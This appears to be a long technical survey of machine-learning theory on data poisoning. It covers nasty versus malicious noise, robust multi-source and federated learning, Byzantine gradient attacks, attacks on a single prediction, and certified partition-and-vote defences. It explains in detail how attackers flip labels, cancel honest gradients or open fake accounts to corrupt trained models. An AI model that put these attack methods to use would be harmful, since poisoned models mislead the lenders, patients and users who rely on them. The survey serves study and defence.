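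Blanc and colleagues prove that no other argument can replace it if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and their existence is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. For any ratio r, however large, there is then a class of rules and a noise rate η with two properties when all inputs are equally likely:

- An efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η.
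- No efficient algorithm learns it well under nasty noise at the much lower rate η/r.

Every rule in the class has a secret key, and the inputs are divided into two parts. In one part, the value side, a pseudorandom function computes the labels from the key. Anyone with the key can easily predict these labels, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from coin tosses.

The key side consists of many blocks of inputs, and all the inputs in a block have the same label, 0 or 1. Read in order, the blocks' labels form a codeword, a long string of bits that encodes the key. With clean data, the learner recovers the key from the codeword and uses it to predict every label on the value side.

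Suppose the key side has a million blocks with about 100 genuine records each, the value side has the same total number of records, and only 1,000 blocks have the label 1. The nasty attacker changes those labels to 0, which takes about 100,000 changes, or one record in 2,000. Every block now has the label 0, whatever the codeword was, so the key side contains no information about the key, and the learner can only guess on the value side. A trusted sample of inputs would not help, because the attacker needs to change only labels.

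The malicious attacker can add about 100 false records with the opposite label to a block, but he can't remove the genuine ones. Because the distribution is known, the learner knows roughly how many genuine records to expect in each block. If only one label appears that often, it must be the true one. If both do, the learner writes a question mark. The attacker can therefore erase a bit of the codeword but can't flip it unnoticed.

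With 100,000 false records, the adversary can erase about 1,000 bits. He could erase exactly the blocks labeled 1, but the question marks left in their place would then reveal to the learner which blocks those were. The codewords belong to an error-correcting code, a set of strings chosen so that a damaged string can be recovered. The surviving bits narrow the possibilities to a short list. The learner tests each candidate on the value side, where the right key fits nearly all the records and a wrong one fits only about half.

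(Because the codewords contain so few 1s, they are too far from random to serve as keys themselves. The construction computes the key from the codeword and a short extra string, and the learner tries every possible extra string.)

A learner with unlimited time could defeat the nasty attacker by trying every key. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does this in effect, and its error would be at most about 2η. The attack therefore leaves enough information in the data to learn from, but makes extracting it computationally infeasible.

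This doesn't contradict the theorem for distribution-independent learning, because the class doesn't meet the theorem's condition. If all inputs came from the value side, no efficient algorithm could learn the class even from clean data.

### The size of the gap

The gap between the two noise rates is unbounded in theory, but in the proof their ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, so this construction doesn't produce a huge gap at noise rates that a lender might face. The proof's formulas give a class that efficient algorithms can learn at a malicious noise rate of 0.57% but not at a nasty noise rate of 0.1%, a ratio of almost six. At a nasty rate of one in a million, the ratio is about 11. A ratio of 100 requires a nasty rate below one in 10^59, and no data set is large enough to contain even one corrupted record at that rate.

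The damage can still be severe at a corruption rate of 0.1%. ERM would have an error of at most about 0.2%, whereas an efficient learner has to guess on the whole value side. Blanc and colleagues state that efficient learners can reach at most 51% accuracy. But with the proportions in their proof, about half of all inputs are on the key side, where predicting 0 is nearly always right, so a learner that predicts 0 there and guesses on the value side reaches about 75%. A smaller key side would bring this closer to 50%.

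Loan outcomes are unlikely to follow a pseudorandom function whose key is written into a special set of applications. In the Columbia University interview, Huang calls the function unnatural and says that nasty noise may not be much harder than malicious noise for natural functions. The theorem rules out a general method for converting fixed-distribution algorithms, but it doesn't show that any algorithm in use is vulnerable.

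### Algorithms that ignore contradictory examples

The learner in this construction gets its advantage from contradictions. If the same input appears with both labels, one of the two examples must be false, so the learner can detect that the attacker tampered with the data at that input. Many ordinary algorithms don't use this information. Blanc and colleagues call an algorithm ICE, for "ignores contradictory examples", if adding the pair (x, 0) and (x, 1) to its data never changes its output.

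ERM is an ICE algorithm, as long as a contradictory pair doesn't affect how it breaks ties. Every rule gets exactly one of the two examples wrong, so the pair adds one error to every rule's count and the ranking stays the same. Another large family of ICE algorithms uses the data only to estimate how strongly various features correlate with the label. With labels written as −1 and +1, a contradictory pair contributes zero to each estimate.

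For ICE algorithms, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two. If an efficient ICE algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η on some distribution, then for any fixed c < 1/2, an efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at rate cη on the same distribution, with almost the same error.

The reason is that a malicious attacker can imitate a nasty one by doing twice as much work. Suppose the bureau has a file of 9,000 genuine records and replaces 400 of them with false ones. A malicious attacker who may add 1,000 records to the same 9,000 can do the following:

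1. He adds 400 copies of the records that the bureau replaced, with the opposite labels. Each copy cancels the original.
2. He adds the bureau's 400 false records.
3. He uses up his other 200 records on 100 contradictory pairs, which cancel each other.

After the cancellations, 9,000 records remain, the same ones as in the bureau's file. The algorithm withstands the malicious attacker by assumption, so it must also withstand the bureau. The malicious attacker has to know the whole file to reproduce the bureau's result, but with subsampling, an algorithm that tolerates ordinary malicious noise also tolerates the strong variant, in which the attacker has that knowledge.

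The known limits for ERM fit this result. Its worst error is 11.1% at a malicious noise rate of 10%, and 10% at a nasty noise rate of 5%.

Blanc and colleagues also prove that the factor of two is necessary, again assuming that one-way functions exist. They use another class with a secret key, but the key side's share of the data is now only slightly larger than the malicious noise rate. If that rate is 1%, a file of 100,000 records has about 1,100 on the key side. The nasty attacker replaces 550 of these with contradictions of the other 550. Every input on the key side then appears with both labels, so no learner can learn anything from that side, whether or not it ignores contradictions. This attack corrupts 0.55% of the file, just over half the malicious noise rate.

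The malicious attacker may add 1,000 records, but about 1,090 genuine ones remain on the key side. Genuine records are still the majority overall, and the code in this construction can recover the key even if nearly half the bits are wrong.

The learner picks each bit at random, with odds that depend on how far one label outnumbers the other after the cancellations. The expected number of wrong bits the attacker causes is then proportional to the number of records he adds. A majority vote in each block wouldn't work, because the attacker could win a vote by adding one more false record than there are genuine ones, and could put all his records into the blocks he targets.

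Contradictions would be weaker evidence of tampering in loan data. The PAC model assumes that a genuine input always has the same label, but two applicants with identical forms can have different outcomes even if nobody tampered with the file. Cancelling such pairs is a reasonable policy when contradictions are common even without tampering. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether it is the best policy for every natural class.

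## Learning when each contributor's data can be told apart

The limits so far, such as η/(1 − η) for fixed answers under malicious noise, assume that the learner doesn't know who supplied which record. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that a learner who knows this can achieve error below these limits. If more than half of the contributors are honest and draw their data from the same distribution, the learner's error approaches the best possible as each contributor sends more data.

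### Ten hospitals in one file

Suppose ten hospitals each send 1,000 patient records to a research group that wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. Three hospitals are corrupt. Diabetics make up 10% of patients, and to keep things simple, all of them are readmitted. The group has to choose between two rules that differ only in what they predict for diabetics.

If the group pools the records, it has about 700 genuine diabetics from the seven honest hospitals. The corrupt hospitals can outnumber them by each inventing 234 diabetics who were not readmitted. ERM then picks the wrong rule, which misclassifies about 10% of patients. If the corrupt hospitals used all 3,000 of their records, they could make ERM misclassify a patient group as large as three sevenths (42.9%) of all patients.

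This attack is obvious if the group knows which hospital sent each record. The true rule makes no errors on the records from seven hospitals and is wrong about 23.4% of the records from each of the other three. If most hospitals are honest, those three must be the corrupt ones.

### Fixed and flexible sets of bad sources

The general model has N sources with m examples each. An attacker controls a fraction α < 1/2 of the sources, and the other k = (1 − α)N are honest. Before the attack, all the examples are drawn independently from one distribution over both inputs and labels, so, as in agnostic learning, the learner only has to come close to the best rule in its class. The attacker sees all the data, knows the learning algorithm, and can replace everything sent by the sources under its control.

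Konstantinov and colleagues consider two attackers. The first controls a set of sources that was fixed before anyone collected data, such as three particular hospitals that hackers have broken into. The second reads the files from all ten hospitals before choosing which three to corrupt. The second resembles the nasty attacker because he can remove the honest files that most hinder him.

### Comparing the sources in pairs

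The same algorithm handles both attackers, and it doesn't need to know α. It relies on a margin s(m), chosen so that with high probability every rule's error rate on m honest examples is within s(m) of its true error. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each pair of sources, find the rule whose error rates on the two sources differ most. This largest difference is the pair's discrepancy.
2. Compare each discrepancy with a threshold of 2s(m). Two honest sources should stay below it, because each source's error rates are within s(m) of the truth.
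3. Mark a source as trusted if it is below the threshold with at least half of the other sources.
4. Merge the data from the trusted sources and run ERM on them.

All the honest sources pass, because they are in the majority and close to one another. A corrupt source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, since the corrupt sources make up less than half of the total. Every rule's error rate on that corrupt source is then within 2s(m) of its error rate on the honest source, and so within 3s(m) of its true error. The corrupt data that pass can therefore distort the comparison between rules only slightly.

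The result is a bound on how much worse the learner does than the best rule in the class:

excess error ≤ 2s(km) + 6α · s(m).

The first term is the error the learner would face with only the km honest examples. The second is the error added by the corrupt sources, which make up at most a share α of the trusted data and can be off by up to 3s(m). Both terms contain a factor of two because the chosen rule can look better than it is while the best rule looks worse than it is. When the VC dimension is finite, s(m) shrinks like 1/√m, so the bound shrinks like 1/√(km) + α/√m, ignoring constants and logarithms.

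The result does not cover computing time. Step 1 is easy when the class has only two rules or consists of cut-offs on a credit score, but for a rich class it requires searching over every rule, as ERM does.

### An attacker who stays below the threshold

The research group can calculate s(m) for its two rules from a standard inequality for averages. With 1,000 records per hospital and 99% confidence, s(m) is 6.7 percentage points, so the threshold is 13.4 points. A corrupt hospital with 234 false records has a discrepancy of about 23.4 points with each honest one. It must be close to five other hospitals but is close to only two, so the algorithm drops its data.

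A more careful attacker puts only 134 false records in each corrupt file, which keeps all three hospitals just below the threshold. The resulting 402 false records outnumber the genuine ones only if diabetics are no more than about 5.7% of patients.

| Records per hospital | Threshold (percentage points) | Error the attacker can force, pooled | Error the attacker can force, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
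| 1,000 | 13.4 | 42.9% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 42.9% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 42.9% | 0.6% |

With more records per hospital, chance differences between honest hospitals shrink, and so does the threshold. A corrupt hospital must then send more accurate data to pass. In the pooled file, hospitals can't be compared, so the attacker's 30% can do as much damage at 100,000 records per hospital as at 1,000.

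In this example, training one rule on each hospital's records and taking a majority vote would be even simpler than the algorithm and would beat it. Each honest hospital has dozens of diabetics and its rule gets them right, so the vote is seven to three. But voting works less well when outcomes depend partly on chance. If even the best rule is wrong about 10% of patients, the honest hospitals' rules may be wrong about different patients. Two honest mistakes about the same patient plus three corrupt votes are enough for a tie, so the vote could fail on up to 35% of patients. The bound from Konstantinov and colleagues still applies here.

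They also conclude that an honest participant gains by sharing data, even with some malicious partners, because the bound for sharing shrinks faster than 1/√m when α is small. Whether sharing improves the guarantee also depends on the constants. For the two rules and 1,000 records each, a hospital that uses only its own data has a guaranteed excess error of at most 10.9 percentage points. Sharing lowers this bound to 7.9 points if one hospital in ten is corrupt, but raises it to 12.1 points with two corrupt hospitals and 16.4 with three. These are upper bounds, so sharing might still reduce the actual error in the last two cases.

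If the attacker chooses the three hospitals after reading the files, the last figure rises only from 16.4 to 17.8 points. But in a pooled file, choosing which records to corrupt roughly doubles the error an attacker can force.

### More sources are no substitute for more data from each

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner that merges all the sources first can't get the same benefit, whatever robust method it uses afterwards. For any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, there is a distribution on which the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1/20. With three corrupt hospitals out of ten, this bound is 5.4%, no matter how many records each hospital sends. The result holds even for the weaker attacker, whose set of sources is fixed, so the advantage of tracking sources doesn't come from facing a more limited attacker.

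Their other negative result is that, if α and m stay the same, the error can exceed α/(8m) with probability above 1/20, however many sources there are. The proof uses an input so rare that it is missing from most sources' data. Suppose a disease affects 15 patients in 100,000. Among 1,000 hospitals with 1,000 records each, about 150 have such a patient, and 300 hospitals are corrupt. The attacker copies each honest file that mentions the disease and reverses the outcome for that patient. The two outcomes are then tied, with otherwise identical files supporting each, and adding more hospitals in the same proportions does not break the tie.

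The floor is only about 0.004% for these hospitals, and it falls if honest sources join while the number of corrupt ones stays constant. A gap remains between this floor, which shrinks like α/m, and the algorithm's guarantee, which shrinks like α/√m.

With 25 records from each of the lender's 400 brokers, the threshold for just two rules is more than 100 percentage points. No discrepancy can be that large, so the algorithm would keep every broker's data and train on the pooled file. The lender would do better with fewer brokers who each send thousands of records.

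### Hospitals with different patients

The model's weakest assumption is that honest sources share one distribution. For example, if 1% of patients at a children's hospital and 30% at a hospital for the elderly are diabetic, the rule that is wrong about diabetics has error rates that differ by 29 percentage points, although both hospitals are honest. With 1,000 records from each hospital, that difference is well above the threshold.

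More data makes this problem worse because the threshold shrinks, so the algorithm can reject an honest hospital over a smaller real difference. If one hospital is unusual, the group loses that hospital's data and perhaps the ability to predict for patients like those it treats. If all ten hospitals differ from one another, the algorithm may reject all of them.

In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Qiao (2018) studied honest sources that have different inputs but agree on the correct labels. In this setting, no algorithm can guarantee a single classifier that is accurate for every honest source, even with unlimited data. Suppose that only two of ten hospitals treat a certain disease. One reports that its patients are always readmitted, and the other reports that they never are. One of the two is lying, but nobody can tell which from the other eight hospitals' records.

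Qiao gives each source its own classifier. Each of the two hospitals gets the rule that fits its own reports, so the honest hospital gets the correct rule. Learning separately from n sources takes n times as much data as learning from one. By sharing data across sources, Qiao's algorithm needs only ηn + ln n times as much, up to a constant factor, where η is the share of corrupt sources and n is at most proportional to the VC dimension. For 400 sources with 10% corrupt, this is about 46 times instead of 400, ignoring the constant factor.

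The algorithm looks for a rule that fits all the data from at least nine tenths of the sources. It tests the rule on fresh data from each source, assigns it to the sources where it does well, and repeats with the rest. When corrupt sources might make up more than a tenth of the remaining sources, it trains a separate classifier for each. With three corrupt hospitals out of ten, that happens at the start, so each honest hospital needs as much data as it would alone. The search also takes exponential time, because it goes through subsets of the sources. Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

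### Making an unlikely failure more likely

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved that an attacker who controls some of the contributors can make a bad outcome more likely under any learning procedure. The bad outcome might be a high error rate or a mistake about one particular patient. If it has probability μ without an attack, an attacker who fully controls a share α of the contributors can raise that probability to at least μ^(1 − α), apart from a small approximation error. Starting from 1%, an attacker who controls half of the contributors can raise it to about 10%, and one who controls three hospitals out of ten can raise it to about 4%.

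The attacker does this without using any false labels. Whenever a corrupt hospital has to send a record, he draws a plausible one and simulates the rest of the training with random genuine data. He repeats this until a simulation produces the bad outcome he wants, then sends that record. The hospital could honestly have sent any of these records, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the attack.

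Konstantinov and colleagues attribute the difference from their own positive result to the assumption that the sources have different distributions. But *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, states that the distributions may all be the same. The two results are instead compatible because the attack can only amplify an existing risk. If enough data has reduced μ to one in a million, three corrupt hospitals raise it to about one in 16,000.

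### Federated learning

The hospitals might prefer not to send patient records at all. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data, and a central server sends out the current model. Each participant calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters to fit its own data better, and sends it back. The server combines the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round.

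The server can match each gradient to its sender and so compare participants, but it has no access to the data behind the gradients. A corrupt participant could therefore ignore its data and send any gradient. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may behave in any way. Sending arbitrary gradients seems to give an attacker more power than poisoning data does, because the attacker can adjust the gradient in every round.

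Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, showed that under certain conditions the extra power makes no difference to where the model ends up. They studied a system in which each participant n has a personal model θₙ and all of them share a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σ (loss of θₙ on participant n's data) + λ · Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²,

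where the second sum pulls the personal models and the global one together. Suppose that an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients that settle down over time. Then a false data set exists that brings the global model as close to the same target as he likes. The argument goes backwards from the gradient:

- The gradient that the attacker finally settles on is one that some personal model would have produced honestly, at least approximately.
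- The attacker uses that personal model to label a large number of inputs.
- Given enough of this data, the system learns the same personal model for him, and it then sends the required gradient in every round.

The proof requires convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global minimum, and a system that learns any participant's preferred model if that participant supplies enough data. Linear and logistic regression meet these requirements, but deep neural networks generally don't, partly because different parameters can compute the same function. The theory essentially applies to training only the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, if the attacker can create inputs that produce whatever internal representation the attack needs.

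In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, one attacker joined ten honest participants who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. He could work out the others' combined gradient from the last change in the global model, then send a gradient that cancelled it and pushed the model towards his target. This attack worked, and so did a data poisoning version with only 2,000 data points.

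The attack succeeded because the penalty is squared, so a participant's pull on the global model grows with its distance from that model. When the penalty used the plain distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ instead, each participant's pull was at most λ, and the gradient attack failed.

Because of the equivalence, older impossibility results about Byzantine participants also apply to data poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can withstand data poisoning by half or more of the participants. If three of ten participants are corrupt, no algorithm can guarantee a global model closer to the honest participants' average than 3/7 of the largest distance between two honest models, even with unlimited data. The factor 3/7 is the pooled limit, α/(1 − α), with α = 0.3. If the honest models are all the same, as in the case that Konstantinov and colleagues covered, the limit is zero.

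### False gradients can do more harm on new data

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found a difference between the two attacks that appears when the model is used on new data, in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They measured stability, meaning how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest record changes. A less stable algorithm has a weaker guarantee that good results on the training data will carry over to new data.

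When f of n participants are corrupt, poisoned data worsens stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f), and false gradients worsen it by a larger amount, proportional to √(f/(n − f)). The proof assumes convex losses and a server that averages the n − f gradients that agree best. It covers only cases where at least a third of the participants are corrupt, so it narrowly excludes a case with three corrupt hospitals out of ten.

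In the proof, the honest participants split into two opposing camps. The corrupt ones send gradients close to those of one camp, so the server discards the other camp's. They also watch what the honest participants send, and if a single honest record changes, they push the model in the opposite direction. The outcome therefore depends on one record. Poisoners can't react this way because they have to choose their data before training starts.

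This is consistent with the earlier equivalence because Farhadkhani and colleagues let the false data set depend on the honest participants' actual data, whereas the poisoners here know only the distributions. When a server can't inspect anyone's data, a defence tested only against poisoned data may be weaker than it looks.

### One attacker with many accounts

All the guarantees in this section depend on the share of sources that are corrupt. On most websites, an attacker can easily raise that share by opening more accounts, whereas setting up a new hospital would be hard. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around six billion fake accounts in 2019.

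Suppose the lender accepts records from anyone who registers as a broker, and the 40 dishonest brokers each register ten times. There are now 400 fake brokers and 360 honest ones. If every account sends the same large number of records, a pooled file is 53% false. The algorithm that compares sources does even worse, because it leaves the lender with only false records to train on. It keeps a broker's records only if they resemble those of more than half of the other brokers. All the fake brokers pass this test, and the honest ones fail because each resembles only 47% of the others.

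Even without fake accounts, a developer could make the same mistake by treating every website that passes on Poison Fountain's output as a separate source.

Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that safe learning requires cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. Signatures help only if new identities are hard to get, since an attacker with 400 accounts could sign data from each one. They also point out that genuine users have reasons to mislead a system, for instance to promote a product or a political view. When there is no agreed right answer, such as on which posts count as abusive, these users can always claim that their data are honest, and rejecting outliers may silence a real minority.

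## Attacks aimed at a single prediction

The guarantees so far limit a classifier's average error, so they offer little protection against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants to change the decision on a single application.

### What a low average can hide

Suppose the credit bureau can change 1% of the lender's 10,000 records. The limit for fixed answers under nasty noise is 2η, so with enough data the lender can keep its average error to about 2%. The limit doesn't determine which applicants make up that 2%. If 190 of the records belong to taxi drivers, all of whom repaid, the bureau can mark 96 of them, just over half, as defaulters. ERM then chooses a rule that refuses taxi drivers, as it did with the seasonal workers. This rule is wrong about every taxi driver, which gives it an average error of 1.9%.

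A classifier with average error E can have an error of up to E/p on a group that makes up a share p of applicants. If E is 2%, the classifier can be wrong about a fifth of a group that makes up 10% of applicants, two fifths of a group that makes up 5%, and everyone in a group that makes up 2% or less.

A bureau that knows who will apply can do more with the same number of records. Suppose that applicants come from 100 occupations of equal size, and that the lender's class of rules can label each occupation either way. Each occupation has about 100 records, so about 51 false labels are enough to reverse the prediction for any one occupation. If the bureau learns that a certain plumber will apply next month, it puts its false labels on plumbers' records, and it can do the same for an applicant from any other occupation. Every applicant is therefore vulnerable, although no single attack makes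 the classifier wrong about more than 1% of them.

### An attacker who knows the test input

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, defined this attack formally. Their main version is essentially nasty noise, except that the attacker sees the test example (x, y) as well as the n clean training examples before he replaces up to ηn of them. He can't change x itself, whereas the user of a backdoor adds a trigger to it. The learner's targeted error is

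Pr[some file S′ that differs from S in at most ηn examples leads the learner to mislabel x],

where S is the clean file and the probability is over the random draws of S and the test example. The attacker may choose a different S′ for every x. In the example with 100 occupations, the targeted error of ERM is therefore close to 100% at a noise rate of about 0.5%, even though each poisoned file produces an average error of only 1%.

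### When the attacker's share shrinks

Gao and colleagues proved that any PAC-learnable class remains learnable under targeted poisoning if the fraction of the training set that the attacker corrupts shrinks towards zero as the set grows. Their method splits the training set into blocks, trains a separate hypothesis on each, and takes a majority vote, so a false record can affect only the vote of the hypothesis trained on its block.

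If the file has n records and the attacker can change b of them, the basic version of the method uses √(bn) blocks. Suppose b is √n. With 10,000 records, the attacker can change 100, and the lender trains on 1,000 blocks of ten. The attacker can reach at most 10% of the blocks, but ten records aren't much to learn from. With 100 million records, the attacker can change 10,000, and the lender has a million blocks of 100. The blocks are ten times as large, and the attacker can reach at most 1% of them.

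If the attacker can reorder, add or remove records, the lender can use a hash of each record to assign it to a block, so that changing one record doesn't move any other. Cutting the file every ten lines wouldn't work, because one extra record at the top would shift all the others and might change every block.

If the attacker can corrupt a constant share of the training data, however small, the outcome can be far worse. Gao and colleagues show this with points on two rings, one above the other, where each ring has its own label. The learner has to separate the rings with a plane through the point midway between them. The attacker picks a short arc around the target and flips the labels on it and on the opposite arc of the other ring. A tilted plane fits the poisoned data perfectly. A learner whose planes keep improving as it gets more data will eventually find the tilted one, so nearly every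 point on the rings is vulnerable.

The theorem applies to any learner whose error on clean data goes to zero, because such a learner must eventually follow the labels in even a very small region. Gao and colleagues' experiments fit the theorem. Among the several kinds of classifier they trained on real data and attacked, those with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable. Two common methods for discouraging a model from memorising its data, dropout and L2 regularisation, didn't help.

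### The best error against a constant share

A learner that gives up on perfect accuracy can limit the damage from an attacker who controls a constant share η of the records. To outvote an attacker who controls ηn records, the lender needs more than 2ηn blocks, so each block can hold at most about 1/(2η) records. The best learners for a class of VC dimension d have an expected error of about d/m after m clean examples, so a learner trained on a clean block of 1/(2η) records has an expected error of about 2dη. This error doesn't depend on the size of the file, because a larger file gives the lender more blocks but not larger ones.

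Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that dη is the right order when some rule in the class is perfect. Their learner uses about 7ηn blocks. For the lender's 10,000 records and η at 0.1%, that means ten false records and 70 blocks of about 143. The proof goes roughly as follows:

- A hypothesis trained on a clean block is wrong about a random applicant with probability at most 7dη, which is 0.7% for the cut-offs, where d = 1.
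- The attacker can reach at most a sixth of the blocks, allowing for rounding.
- The vote can fail only if half the hypotheses are wrong, so at least a third of them must have been wrong without the attacker's help.
- If an average of 0.7% of the hypotheses are wrong about an applicant, then a third of them can be wrong about at most 2.1% of applicants.

This gives a targeted error of at most 21dη. Hanneke and colleagues state the bound as 42dη because they use looser arithmetic and don't try to find the best constant. For the rules that add up 20 weighted details about an applicant, where d = 21, even the tighter bound is 44%, which is too high to be of much use.

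The factor d is unavoidable, for the same reason that the 100 occupations were all vulnerable. A class of VC dimension d has d inputs that it can label in every possible way, so records of one give no information about the labels of the others. Hanneke and colleagues give d − 1 of these inputs a probability of η/2 each and put the rest of the probability on the last one. With d = 21 and η = 1%, 20 rare types of applicant together make up 10% of the population. Each type has about 50 records, and the attacker can change 100. He can therefore relabel every record of the target's type, which leaves the learner with no evidence about the true label. A learner can do no better than guess for these applicants, so its targeted error is at least about 5% for some labelling of the types. The attacker needs to know the target because 100 changes are too few to relabel all 20 types.

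The bound also applies to the two rings. Planes through a fixed point in three dimensions have d = 3, so at a noise rate of 0.01% the voting learner has a targeted error of at most 42 × 3 × 0.01%, or about 1.3%. A learner that keeps improving on clean data would have a targeted error near 100% on a large enough file. The voting learner avoids this because η fixes the size of its blocks, and a block is too small to reveal such a short arc reliably.

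A vote among rules in a class is often not itself a rule in the class, which makes it harder to interpret. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues give a version that returns a single linear rule, but its error bound is of order d³η.

### A certificate for each prediction

Partition and vote also lets the lender calculate how many changed records a particular prediction can withstand. Suppose that 60 of the 70 hypotheses predict that an applicant will repay and ten predict a default. The attacker has to reverse 25 votes to produce a tie, and each reversal requires at least one changed record in a different block. The prediction is therefore safe against any 24 changes. In general, the certificate is

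(votes for the prediction − votes against it)/2 − 1.

An applicant with a vote of 36 to 34 gets a certificate of zero.

The lender can calculate this without a clean file. If the file already contains up to 24 false records, the certificate guarantees that the clean file would have led to the same prediction. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, since 60 hypotheses trained on clean blocks can all make the same mistake.

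Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi had developed a practical version of this defence, which inspired the proof by Gao and colleagues. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites its results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten categories. With 1,000 blocks, the vote was correct for half of the test images and certified to remain so with up to 392 false labels, about 0.8% of the training labels. No certificate can exceed half the number of blocks, here 500.

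Each block in that experiment has only about 50 images, normally far too few to train an image classifier. But if the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy. The learner can first find useful features in all 50,000 images without the labels, then use the labels in each block to connect those features to categories.

Smaller data sets can't be split so finely. Gosch and colleagues tried the method on Cora-ML, a data set of research papers linked by citations, where the task is to identify each paper's subject. Splitting the labels into 80 blocks reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. With 281 blocks, each would have an average of four labelled papers to represent seven subjects. To compensate, they have the model in each block predict labels for other papers, partly by following citations, and then train on those predictions. The predictions in a block don't depend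 on the labels in other blocks, so a false label still affects only one vote.

### Fewer blocks with stronger certificates

The usual certificate is often far too pessimistic because it assumes that one false label is enough to reverse a block's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels each block can withstand, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change the overall result.

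Suppose ten blocks vote eight to two for "cat" over "dog", and a tie would leave the answer as "cat". The attacker has to reverse four votes, so the usual certificate is three false labels. If the four easiest blocks to reverse require 20, 25, 30 and 35 false labels, the attacker needs 110, and the certificate rises to 109.

On CIFAR-10, ten blocks with this improved certificate withstood up to 26.5% more false labels, at the median, than 1,000 blocks with the usual one. A developer might therefore get better protection by training ten models than a thousand. But the main results cover only label changes and use an idealised neural network of infinite width, which makes it possible to calculate each block's resistance exactly. This calculation is much harder for ordinary networks, and existing methods either become too slow or give very loose bounds.

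### When no rule is perfect

The dη bound assumes that some rule in the class labels every example correctly. If even the best rule makes mistakes, a learner that always gives the same output for the same file can fail badly.

Suppose the lender serves only applicants without a credit history, whose records all look alike, and half of them repay. Nobody can predict such an applicant's outcome with an error below 50%. Among 10,000 records, the number of repaid loans is typically within 50 of 5,000. If the lender predicts whatever the majority did, an attacker who knows that the next applicant will repay can relabel enough records to make defaults the majority. If the next applicant will default, the attacker can make repayments the majority. Changing 150 records, or 1.5% of the file, is almost always enough, so the lender would be wrong about nearly every applicant. Hanneke and colleagues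 proved that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness, which lets an attacker raise its error to about twice that of the best rule.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that randomised learners can do better. The lowest achievable excess error over the best rule is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, which is much larger than dη when dη is small. For example, with d = 21 and η at 0.01%, dη is 0.21% and √(dη) is 4.6%.

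### The poisoned coin

The square root comes from a problem about a coin. A learner sees many tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p and has to predict one more toss. The attacker knows the result of that toss and can change a share η of the tosses the learner sees. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses.

Suppose η = 1%. If p is 60%, predicting heads gives an error of 40% and predicting tails gives an error of 60%. A learner that predicts tails more than a quarter of the time therefore has an excess error above five percentage points even without an attack. Keeping the excess error within five points requires F(60%) to be at least 75% and, by the same reasoning, F(40%) to be at most 25%.

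So F has to rise by at least 50 points as p goes from 40% to 60%. If we divide this range into ten steps of two points each, F must rise by at least five points in at least one of them. If this happens between 50% and 52%, the attacker uses a coin with p = 51%. By changing about 1% of the tosses, he can make it look like a 50% coin or a 52% coin. He makes heads look less common when the hidden toss is heads, and more common when it is tails. The learner is then at least five points more likely to predict heads when the answer is tails than when it is heads, which gives an excess error of at least 2.5 points.

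For a general η, the range is 2√η wide and each step is 2η wide, so there are 1/√η steps. F rises by at least √η/2 over at least one step, and the excess error is at least √η/4. The number of tosses the attacker must change varies by chance, so the full proof has a worse constant. A learner could make F rise more slowly by spreading the change over a wider range of p, but it would then make more mistakes on clean data.

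With d coins, the attacker can make all ηn of his changes to tosses of the coin that the learner has to predict. Only about n/d of the tosses come from that coin, so he changes a share of about dη of its tosses, and √η becomes √(dη). In the proof, each coin's probability is drawn independently at random so that the learner can't use the other coins as clues.

### How randomness helps the learner

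A learner can match this limit for one coin, up to a constant factor, by drawing a random subsample of about 1/η tosses and following its majority. At η = 1%, the subsample has 100 tosses, and about one of them is false. A single false toss matters only if the others are almost evenly split, and 100 fair tosses split exactly evenly about 8% of the time.

This doesn't work for every class, because a learner for a more complicated class might change its hypothesis completely in response to a single false record. For a finite class of N rules, Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose a rule at random, with probability proportional to

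e^(−t · error rate on the file), where t = √(ln N / η).

The method comes from differential privacy, a field that designs algorithms whose output barely depends on any one person's record. With 1,001 cut-offs and η at 0.01%, t is about 263, so a cut-off whose error rate is one percentage point higher than another's is about a fourteenth as likely to be chosen. The attacker can change each cut-off's error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which changes its probability of selection by at most about 5%. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random subsample to reduce it to a finite list of representative rules.

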